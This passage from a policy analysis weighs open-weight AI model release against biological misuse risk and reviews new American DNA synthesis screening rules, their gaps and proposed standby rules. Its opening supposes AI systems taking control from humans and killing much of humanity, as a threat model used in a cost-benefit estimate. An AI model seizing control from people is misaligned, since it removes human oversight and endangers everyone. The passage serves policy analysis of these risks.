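But the same weighing put the chance that AI systems take control from humans at roughly 30%, and the expected share of humanity killed, mostly as a result, at perhaps 20%. That is 1.6 billion expected deaths in a population of eight billion. Open release would offset a year's 100,000 deaths if it reduced the 1.6 billion by one part in 16,000. It might do so by helping outside researchers make AI safer, or by showing the public what AI can do. On this view, people mainly worried about losing control should not campaign against open models at this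 level of ability, although they need not campaign for them either. The argument does not hold for models that can greatly speed up AI research or copy themselves and operate independently, and it probably fails for models that help scientists develop new weapons.

The conclusion depends on effects too small to measure. Open weights may also help people build more powerful AI sooner. If that raised the expected 1.6 billion deaths by one part in 16,000, it would double the expected deaths from publishing instead of offsetting them. The argument also depends on a very high estimate of the danger from AI itself. If the expected toll were 0.1% of humanity, or eight million people, open release would have to reduce it by one part in 80 to offset the biological deaths, which would be a large effect for outside research to have. The number of biological deaths is uncertain too, but there is much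 less doubt that open release would increase it.

### The new American rules on ordering DNA

The same weighing supported better synthesis screening, which does not depend on settling the argument about open models. The main change in the American policy of 5 November 2026 is outside checks on suppliers, who used to vouch for themselves. According to NTI, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now write the screening standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences, and test suppliers and their software. Verified screening systems will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that verified software has not approved, with limited exceptions for offline use. Offenders can lose access to federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

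An executive order of 5 May 2025 required a new framework, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the federal health preparedness office. The policy came out 18 months later and, as 王 reports, phases in over 340 days. It therefore takes full effect about 29 months after the order, longer than the 16 months that followed the first anthrax diagnosis or the 23 that followed Harris's arrest. Governments do not seem to work faster when nobody has been attacked, but if they start early, the delay may be over before the first attack.

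The policy will still have several gaps in October 2027. It does not cover privately funded buyers, suppliers' sales outside the United States to people without federal grants, or benchtop machines already in use. It encourages manufacturers to buy back old machines or accept them as trade-ins, but does not require it. NIST's work depends on funding that may not arrive. Drew Endy of Stanford University raised this concern, though he called the move to verified screening real progress. A later administration could also rewrite the policy, since it is not a law.

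Competition between suppliers worsens the gap for private buyers. Suppliers have had screening software since the mid-2000s, as Epstein and colleagues recount, but its use was voluntary. Gammack, who heads a company that makes synthetic DNA, says in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a supplier that skips screening may win business, because screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means turning customers away. A company with no federally funded customers still has little reason to pay for screening.

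Only Congress can require gene synthesis screening for the whole American market. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would direct the commerce secretary to make gene synthesis companies screen their orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The House has its own bill, and NTI wants Congress to combine the two early in 2027 and require binding rules within a year. Even on that schedule, private buyers might not face compulsory screening until 2028.

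Hopkins argues that American rules could also spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers may adopt them to keep selling to American customers. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are pursuing their own measures. Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, in which regulated companies gain too much influence over the rules. That risk deserves attention here because the largest suppliers were among those who asked for the rules, and they can probably afford them more easily than small suppliers can.

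Screening would not be reliable even if every supplier did it. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, which funds work in this field. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies only to the companies that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order. An attacker who sought out a lax supplier could have a better chance of success than the remaining 28% suggests, which is why Sentinel Bio also wants to keep attackers uncertain about which suppliers are lax.

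Monrad and colleagues, who have promoted screening for years, acknowledge that new laboratory techniques and more capable AI agents are weakening current screening, and that it could become less robust than they had hoped. They are working on better methods. They also want checks on contract laboratories, automated laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens, and better ways to report signs of misuse to the police.

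If no attack comes, the main burdens will be paperwork, some delayed orders and more work for universities' biosafety staff. The heads of AI and DNA companies who called for compulsory screening described it as one of the most effective and least restrictive measures available, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. The claim that it is among the least restrictive is easier to defend, because nobody knows how well screening would work against a capable attacker. The company heads also asked for compulsory records, which would help investigators trace an order if screening failed to stop an attack.

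### Standby rules

Some controls would be too disruptive to keep in force all the time. During an emergency, a government might want to delay every sensitive DNA order or stop all new releases of open-weight models with strong biological abilities. It could write the rules now and activate them when a defined event occurs. Legislators would have to settle in advance who can activate the rules, what evidence is enough, which laboratories are exempt and when the rules expire. South Korea's prepared procedure for authorising COVID-19 tests worked in a similar way, although it loosened controls.

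Standby rules can protect against imitators nearly as well as permanent ones. In the example of 36 imitators using open-weight models over three years, 26 got past the controls when supplier rules took effect 16 months after the attack. If standby rules took effect after two weeks, about 18 would, almost exactly as many as if the rules had been in force from the day of the attack. But standby rules do nothing to stop the first attacker, and they still depend on investigators recognizing that the first attack was deliberate. If that took a year, as it did in Oregon, about 24 imitators would get through.

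A government that waited for proof of AI help might never act on an attack planned with a private copy of a model. It could instead act on weaker evidence, but only for a short time. For instance, reasonable suspicion of a deliberate release could trigger extra checks on DNA orders, which would end after 60 days unless officials renewed them. A false alarm would then slow orders for two months. More damaging restrictions could require stronger evidence.

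A law could activate the same rules without waiting for an attack, when a government laboratory finds that a model greatly helps beginners with laboratory work or when one of the National Academies' indicators appears. This would turn an if-then commitment into a legal obligation that a company could not drop by rewriting its own policy.

Standby rules also need preparation. On 13 October 2026, an American standard for screening DNA orders was due to switch from checking whether an order resembled a known threat to checking what the ordered sequence could do. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reports that 11 days before the deadline, the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised. Suppliers had known the date well in advance. In an emergency they might have a few days' notice, so the software, guidance and list of exempt laboratories would have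 to exist already, and officials would have to practise using them.

The table compares the main measures. The costs are judgements, because few of them have been measured.

| Measure | What sets it off | Needs a warning event? | Cost if no attack comes | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New rules after an attack | A recognised attack | Yes | Almost none | Yes |
| Standby rules | An attack, a test result or another defined event | Only if an attack is the trigger | Preparation, and disruption from false alarms | Yes, and they can expire automatically |
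| If-then commitments | A test result | No | Testing, and delays if a result is misleading | Yes, and a company can also abandon a voluntary promise |
| Watching the National Academies' indicators | A new dataset or other stated development | No | Staff to monitor research | Yes, but published data cannot be recalled |
| Restricting the riskiest pathogen data | Nothing | No | Slower research on some pathogens | Yes, by opening access later |
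| Withholding the most capable weights | Nothing, or a test result | No | Lost research and defensive uses, and more concentrated power | Yes, by publishing later |
| Synthesis screening | Nothing | No | Higher costs and some delayed orders | Yes |
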